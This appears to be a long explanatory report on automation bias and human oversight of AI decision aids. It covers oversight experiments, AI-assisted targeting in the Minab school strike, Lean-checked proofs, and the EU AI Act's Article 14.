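People may also accept a mistake because rejecting it means more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers chose the figures themselves but told participants they came from an AI. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong.

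Those participants accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was no lower than that of the others (68% against 66%). The extra work seems to have discouraged both good and bad overrides.

People who disliked AI were more accurate than those who liked it. But four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so rejecting them all would have earned 57% and accepting them all 43%. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, the people who disliked AI might have done worse.

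A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because knowledge rather than effort limited performance. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules.

### Fluent answers with no known error rate

Breast-screening software does one job, so a hospital can count the software's errors over thousands of similar cases. A chatbot answers questions about films, tax and rashes, and is more reliable on some subjects than others. Its average accuracy across all subjects would be a poor guide to whether its next answer is right.

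The difficulty of a question is also a poor guide to whether a chatbot will answer it well. Bengio and colleagues described AI abilities in early 2026 as "jagged", because systems that could answer expert-level science questions still struggled to count the objects in a picture. A person who can answer such questions can nearly always count the objects. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people tend to take success in one area as evidence of broader competence, and may then rely on a chatbot for something it does badly, such as help in a mental health crisis.

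The wording often gives no warning that an answer may be wrong either. When asked what Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, Step 3.5 Flash named a 2007 Fiat 500. She drives a 2008 Toyota Aygo. The year makes the answer sound researched, but a model can produce a year as easily for a wrong car as for the right one. Unlike a risk score of 14 out of 20, the answer doesn't look like an estimate.

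Marcoccia and colleagues note that a web search might turn up sources that disagree, while a chatbot gives a single answer. Asking several chatbots can reveal some of that disagreement. For Monica's vehicle, one of the three leading chatbots suggested a scooter, another suggested no car of her own, and the third suggested a 2016 Toyota Auris. Anyone who saw all three answers would have had good reason to write "I don't know". Agreement between the chatbots would be weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

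### Scientists who rely on AI

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that scientists are vulnerable too. No scientist can understand everything, so they all depend on what others know, and people easily mistake that knowledge for their own. Messeri and Crockett cite an experiment in which people who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon felt they understood it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about how it worked.

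An AI that predicts well could have the same effect. If a model correctly predicts 97% of the cases of a disease, researchers may feel that they understand the disease, even if the model relies on patterns unrelated to the disease's cause. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of explanatory depth.

They also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists study the hypotheses that AI tools can test and come to believe there are no others. This resembles the last step of the McNamara fallacy. A milder version happened when social scientists began running studies online. They used more questionnaires and observed behaviour less, because questionnaires are easy to put on a website. More accurate AI would not solve the problem, and could worsen it by making the tools more tempting.

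Messeri and Crockett do not oppose using AI in research, and they see little risk in using it for work a scientist could do unaided. Their evidence comes mostly from studies of other people and older technologies, so it shows that these illusions are plausible but not how common they are among scientists who use AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for narrowing in the range of subjects covered by 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. They used a language model to identify the papers that had used AI, about 311,000 in total. They used another model to represent each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely random batches of papers were spread.

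Batches of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. AI use was most common in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity and funding made little difference. Individual scientists still had good reasons to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations.

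According to the study's summary, AI "shrinks" the range of topics studied, but the comparison does not support so strong a claim. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and a cluster of similar papers does not narrow science if scientists write them in addition to their other work. Papers that use similar methods also describe them in similar words, which might make their subjects look more alike than they are. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data predate chatbots, though the early figures for generative AI look similar.

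### Simulated survey respondents

Some social scientists want to replace human participants with language models, which can answer hundreds of questions cheaply and without getting tired. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave an early model, GPT-3, short descriptions of real Americans and found that its answers closely followed the patterns in political surveys. The next year, Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 people, using a two-hour interview with each. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later.

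Messeri and Crockett object that a model may appear to represent everyone while reflecting the views that dominate its training data. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues tested ChatGPT on how Americans feel about various social groups. Its average answers were close to those in a real survey, but they varied too little, which is a serious fault if a researcher wants to know about people with unusual views. The same instructions also gave different results a few months later.

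Simulated answers may well be good enough to try out a draft questionnaire. Replacing the survey itself is riskier, because researchers need human answers to check the simulation, just as Google needed the CDC's figures to check its flu estimates. Park's simulations also depended on long interviews with real people.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can use an AI's answer without trusting the AI. Lean, a program introduced in 2013, checks whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive the proof sounds and whoever wrote it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this checking reduces mathematicians' need to check their work repeatedly by hand.

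In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They didn't need anyone to read all 17 million lines, which would have been impossible in a day.

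People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does. If a mistake in a definition means that no number fits it, Lean will accept a proof that all such numbers are even, and the proof will be worthless. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) included a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in July 2025, 16 months before the proof, so mathematicians already had a human-written version to inspect. They also have to trust Lean's core checking program, but it is far smaller than the proof, and every other Lean proof depends on it too.

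A reliable way to check results can also give people a reason to wait before publishing them. In September 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster published three results related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. He withheld a fourth because the proof assistant Lean had not finished verifying it, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

Bainbridge thought it impossible for operators to approve decisions that they could not have made themselves. Lean avoids this problem because checking a formal proof is much easier than finding one. Some other AI outputs are also fairly easy to check, such as a quotation from a document that the user can open. But a diagnosis or a forecast has no such quick check. Lean also establishes only that a theorem is true, and someone who wants to know why still has to study the argument.

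## The strike on a school in Minab and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile that appears to have been American hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The US military's official target database still listed the site as a naval facility. A recent satellite photograph or an internet search will often show whether a building is a school, so this is usually much easier to check than a diagnosis or a forecast.

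American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System, software that uses AI to find targets and plan strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published its investigation of the school strike by 26 November. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from unnamed officials, who disagree about how far AI was to blame.

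### The school and the dead

The school had once been part of the naval base, but a wall had separated the two since 2015, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* describes preliminary findings that a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school in a strike meant for a nearby Revolutionary Guard facility. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, according to an AP reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in July.

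Published death tolls differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175.

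Later totals are lower. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). State media had reported more deaths than that among children alone. O'Connor gives 156 deaths, including 120 children. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) puts the number of schoolchildren at 123. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026), which draws on the conflict research group's own records of victims' names and ages, gives more than 100.

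### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military work. The data company Palantir is the main builder of the Maven Smart System, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. The software can put drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources.

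Maven's image-recognition models search satellite pictures and video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. The user can select a box, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike, and watch the result. A language model, so far Anthropic's Claude, lets users ask questions in plain language and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. A commander still formally decides what to strike, so Maven is a decision aid.

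Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. In military exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq War targeting team of more than 2,000 people. GZERO Media (2026), citing Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards.

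CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But these figures measure speed and staffing, not how many targets were right. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites older Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven has probably improved since. Those data also concern recognising objects, whereas the difficulty at Minab was knowing how a building was now being used.

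### A note in a separate tool

According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an American intelligence analyst saw in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old.

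The target database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 government auditors criticised long-standing faults in the system. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old.

This differs from the McNamara fallacy because the military had collected the evidence but kept it where the people choosing targets would not see it. Software that combines 179 sources on one map may make a missing source harder to notice, because the map can look complete without it.

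### People, old data or AI?

Early accounts mostly cleared AI of blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it "human error in wartime", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the base would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one that staff select in advance. Military lawyers examine Central Command's list of such targets, which the US has compiled over decades. Reviewers recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether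 anyone requested one for Minab.

Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. His argument is reasonable as a claim about what AI could have done, but it is little evidence of how staff used the AI they had. His sources also spoke before the military investigators reported to Central Command.

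The Arms Control Association's article also describes a preliminary assessment by Central Command that fits less well with the early accounts. According to that assessment, the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The descriptions of a list that people compiled over decades and a list generated by AI could both be accurate if Maven drew some of its suggestions from the old entries.

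In July, CNN reported a different failure. Three sources said senior officers had repeatedly received warnings to re-verify old intelligence and had ignored them for "expediency". According to The New Arab's summary, the warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review. IBTimes UK's summary lists three contributing causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. Its headline, however, says that the Pentagon "blames" the AI system. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Outlook India reported that month that Palantir saw no evidence its software was at fault.

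Palantir's answer would not settle whether people relied on the software too much, because a program can work as designed while its users expect it to do more.

The official investigation has been slow and secretive. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* summarises another CNN report from July. A general from outside Central Command led an inquiry that began in March and delivered its findings in April. Officials wanted to look further into the causes because the mistakes went back years. The military had not ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows such a strike. One source said this review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a review contradicted President Trump's claims about the damage to Iran's nuclear sites.

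On 13 July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the investigation of the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave to each cause.

### What kind of error would it be?

Bloomberg reportedly also found that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. If so, they made an omission error by treating the lack of a flag as a sign that the record was current, much as Skitka's students assumed their gauges were normal when a monitoring aid gave no alert. The students' aid was designed to alert them to abnormal readings, but no public account shows that Maven's designers meant it to check the age of every record.

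CNN's report points to almost the opposite mistake, under-reliance, if the software warned officers that the data were old and they went ahead anyway. The warnings seem to have concerned old intelligence in general, so they may not have mentioned the school. Both reports could also be true of different people, since a senior officer may have dismissed the warnings while someone more junior assumed the system would have flagged any serious problem.

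If Maven recommended the site and an officer approved it, the approval could be a commission error, but only if contrary evidence was available. Only people with the right tool could see the analyst's note, but the business listing and recent satellite pictures were probably available, since reporters found them with little more than a search. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, however, an officer who had no time to search did not show automation bias.

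David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this doesn't show whether that person checked the target. American targeting rules make target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but it remains unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

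### Speed and staffing

Strikes on 1,000 targets in 24 hours work out at one every 86 seconds. This doesn't mean that each target got 86 seconds of thought, because staff had chosen many of them long before. But all of them needed a fresh check at about the same time. A simple formula shows why the pace matters:

wrong strikes = targets × share of records that are out of date × share of those that checkers miss

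Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of target records are dangerously out of date and checkers miss 20% of those. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies that the earlier limit was about 100 targets a day. At that rate, there would be one wrong strike every five days. At 1,000 targets a day, there would be two every day, even if checkers still missed only 20% of the bad records. If they had less time and missed half, there would be five a day.

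Nobody in this example trusts the software more than before, so a disaster like Minab can be explained without over-reliance. The software still contributes by making the faster pace possible. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the material on each target. He also thought leaders had confused the speed and number of strikes with success, much as the US Air Force had in Vietnam. After a month, American forces had hit 13,000 targets in Iran. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly said the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war went on.

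Staff cuts could also explain much of the mistake. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had improved their procedures in recent years by drawing on several sources of intelligence and on teams that advised about civilians near a target. Lawfare argues that the Pentagon scrapped practices designed to prevent this kind of mistake. Someone whose job was to look for schools near a naval base might well have found this one, whether or not the targeting involved AI.

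Some of the weakness predates the cuts. Jack Shanahan, the general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to do it. But he also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

AI might help with this problem. Some targeting experts want software to compare each entry with public sources such as Google Maps and flag mismatches for a person to examine. That check would be easy to run and could have flagged the school. But it would also give staff much better reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike, so they might miss schools that appear on no public map.

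Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up such errors. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. If CNN's account is right, the military had put off its usual check after the Minab strike for more than four months while it continued to strike Iran.

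### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Hardly any experiments have tested how soldiers respond to advice from AI. In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify military aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes that study and a repeat of it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

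Participants had to judge from an aircraft's wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, after answering, they received a suggestion, which they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly chose whether the suggestion was right, and they described its source as either extensively tested or still being tested.

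In the nine-country study, over-reliance varied with people's experience with AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are especially overconfident. The study provides little evidence about experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

For the comparison with West Point, Kahn and colleagues selected 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see all three features.

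| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The third row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, attitudes to AI, experience with AI and practice scores. Its percentages are higher because it excludes rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice.

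The last row seems to show severe under-reliance in both groups, but it probably doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. However, the percentages for the public seem to cover every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the person and the AI already agreed. The 702 people had five easy rounds each, or 3,510 in total, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 1,580. The percentages are based on 1,592.

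A person who correctly answered "enemy" and then received the suggestion "enemy" had no reason to change their answer, but would count in the last row as rejecting right advice. About half of the advice was right, so if the public's 718 "rejections" were all real, people refused about nine out of ten pieces of right advice, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues warn that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. It therefore can't show how common algorithm aversion was in either group.

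The result for wrong advice is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets had studied AI and military decision-making, which may have helped. They also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They were also better at the task. The public scored 52% in the practice rounds, where guessing would give 50%, which suggests that many had little basis for rejecting any advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure a person's skill only roughly.

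Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds, compared with 4.6%), while the public made no such distinction. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of better-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory a good test record is a sensible reason to trust a system. In the experiment, however, favouring the well-tested source did not affect accuracy, because the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description. Neither group clearly favoured the AI over the human analyst.

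### How much this says about combat

The experiment could detect only commission errors, because participants never had to notice a problem without a suggestion from the system. It therefore can't show whether cadets would wrongly rely on a system to flag outdated records. The evidence they needed, the tail shape, was also on the screen, while the equivalent evidence at Minab was a note in another program or an online listing.

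The aid was also unusually poor, giving wrong advice half the time. An officer who has approved hundreds of good recommendations may check less carefully than the cadets did. But the cadets risked nothing by being wrong, and an officer who knows that people may die might take more care.

The task most resembles the one facing the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgment. Training them to be more sceptical of computers would not have helped.

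Kahn and colleagues also point out that an army's procedures can cause over-reliance, for example by instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Training individuals would do little about that, and they suggest testing whole teams instead. A test that more closely resembled the Minab case would give a team a deadline, an optional step for checking the intelligence, and a long list of targets, including one that an internet search would show to be a school.

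## The EU rule that overseers must be aware of automation bias

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers many civilian decision aids but exempts military systems such as Maven. It names automation bias in Article 14, which requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They found little in the drafting history to explain why lawmakers chose this bias over others, such as algorithm aversion.

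### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the European Commission's official text, *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

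Laux and Ruschemeier think this division fits the psychology of automation bias badly. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload and working environment, which also affect the bias. Only the provider's duties mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers' obligation to train and support overseers implies a similar duty.

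A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation is important because the pairs in Skitka's experiment watched the same aid together and did no better than people working alone.

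A company can't avoid these duties just by having a person review the output. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". But providers may decide for themselves that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system only compares decisions people have already made with earlier patterns and isn't meant to influence those decisions without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias could undermine that review, and Article 14 would not apply because the system would no longer count as high-risk.

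The Dutch model that selected childcare-benefit claims for checking would probably be high-risk under the Act. Robodebt probably would not count as AI, because people wrote its whole formula and the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs.

### When the duty applies

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new compliance dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14.

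| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used in listed areas, including employment, education, essential services, policing, migration and the courts | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The areas listed in the first row come from *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

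Many older systems will remain exempt after these dates. If a provider first sells a credit-scoring model in mid-2027, a bank could still be using it in 2035 without complying, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The July regulation also weakened a general duty, already in force, to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

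### How much deference is too much?

A large provider that breaks Article 14 could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but an inspector would find it hard to prove a breach.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will assume a warning in the manual is enough. They think this would be a misreading, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, evidence that overseers defer too much could show that the provider has failed.

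Suppose an inspector finds that a benefits officer accepted 990 of a system's 1,000 recommendations. If the system was wrong 10 times and the officer rejected exactly those recommendations, the officer made no mistakes. If it was wrong 100 times, the officer accepted at least 90 wrong recommendations, with the same 99% acceptance rate. Even that wouldn't prove automation bias in the strict sense unless the officer could have found evidence against them.

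A regulator could not say how much deference is too much without knowing how accurate the system is, how accurate the officer would be alone, and how serious each kind of error is. The Act sets no threshold. A court would also usually examine one decision, while a bias becomes visible only over many. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look for evidence that an officer paid little attention, such as time stamps.

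People sometimes disagree about which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers it unfair if women's selection rate is less than 80% of men's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. Selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who approves the list may be deferring to the system, or may reasonably think that a difference of one person means little.

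Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may avoid the problem of proving what an overseer was aware of. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender's choice depends heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR, even though a person formally makes the final decision.

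### Green's case against relying on overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that most rest on an untested assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Experiments suggest that people often can't, and that they also override good advice. An agency can nevertheless point to the overseer as a safeguard and adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise justify. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

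Green proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, describes this as a move from human to institutional oversight.

The AI Act includes only part of this. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and some companies must assess its effect on fundamental rights and describe how they will oversee it, but they don't have to show that this oversight catches errors. Providers of most systems in the listed areas also assess their own compliance, and only some biometric systems need outside assessment.

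One reply to Green is that imperfect checks still catch errors. Allegheny County's call screeners overrode many faulty scores, and Robodebt got much worse after the department stopped having officers check each file. A human decision-maker can also hear an appeal, explain a decision and take responsibility for it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias could reflect a choice by lawmakers to protect human autonomy, even if overseers sometimes wrongly reject good advice.

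The argument from responsibility is weaker when the overseer has little real control. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Giving overseers authority and support, as Article 26 requires, should help, but only if they have enough time to use that authority. Green wanted agencies to show that human checks work, not to abolish them, so the examples from Allegheny and Australia don't refute his proposal. The examples suggest that some agencies could pass his test.

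Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in 2026 that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, both impede human oversight and wear down the skills it needs. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to finish a job, and each step has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious error. About 18% of jobs will contain at least one. A person who has to approve every step will see about 999 harmless requests for each harmful one, and people are bad at watching for such rare events. If they review only the finished job, they may not be able to find the faulty step.

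In both arrangements, the agent does the work that would have kept the person in practice. How much skill people lose is uncertain, because the colonoscopy studies conflict. But an overseer who never learned the skill, because an agent had always done the work, would be in a worse position than the experienced doctors in those studies.

### Awareness and training

Displaying the word "Verify" had no effect in Skitka's simulator, although a permanent warning on the screen would be the easiest way to raise awareness. Training students in that simulator about people's typical errors reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Such training is worth having, but completing it is weak evidence that someone can oversee a system for years.

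Measures against automation bias can also go too far. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the Act gives providers a reason to make overseers doubt good outputs, because it mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. The deployer and the people affected by its decisions would bear the consequences.

The same remedy can therefore help with one system and do harm with another. Suppose a measure makes people reject an additional 20% of all wrong advice and an additional 5% of all right advice, in 1,000 yes-or-no cases. (These figures are invented.)

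| Accuracy of the aid | More wrong advice rejected | More right advice rejected | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 35 | +25 |
| 80% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 90% | 20 | 45 | −25 |

Many experimenters use an aid that is often wrong, and they could in good faith recommend this measure to a hospital where it would make decisions worse.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who must answer before seeing the machine's suggestion can't simply adopt it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose substitutes for a high-carbohydrate ingredient. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate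 it. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

A 2022 study of professionals was less encouraging. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

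The radiologists took no longer overall when they recorded a first answer. The record would also let an inspector count the good and bad changes to that answer, as a hospital could with its mammogram readings.

### Showing the system's confidence

A confidence figure should help people decide when to check an AI's answer. In a small experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020), people predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. When they could see the AI's confidence, they followed it more on high-confidence cases, as they should, but their decisions were no more accurate than without the figure. Doubting the AI when its confidence is low helps only if the person can do better on those cases.

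Words can also convey uncertainty. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with the help of a simulated AI search engine. When the search engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect.

Such signals are useful only if they separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. If the aid in the opening example showed its 90% average accuracy on every case, users could not tell the common cases from the rare ones on which it was usually wrong. A regulator could require providers to test confidence figures separately for different kinds of case, but nobody can do that for kinds that the data don't distinguish.

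Accurate confidence figures don't always produce the best decisions either. In 2022, Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou found that exaggerating an AI's confidence could improve people's final answers, which makes sense if people would otherwise give good advice too little weight. But a regulator could hardly require a system to mislead its users, and exaggeration would do harm where people already trust the system too much.

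### Explanations that people can check

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output, and many providers will try to meet this requirement with explanations. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering law-school admission questions, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and brought no clear improvement over showing only the AI's confidence.

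In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues got better results in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. In difficult mazes, explanations such as a highlighted path reduced over-reliance, because checking whether the path crossed a wall was much easier than solving the maze. In easy mazes, the explanations made little difference because people could check the answer without them. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when more money was at stake.

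An explanation may instead make the system look competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help. Some also saw which features had influenced each recommendation. The researchers counted how often people abandoned a correct first answer for a wrong one from the AI. Seeing the system as more transparent directly reduced these switches. But it also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and made them hold it more responsible for the decision, and both were linked to more switches.

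The overall effect is the sum of these influences:

total effect = direct effect + effect through trust + effect through responsibility

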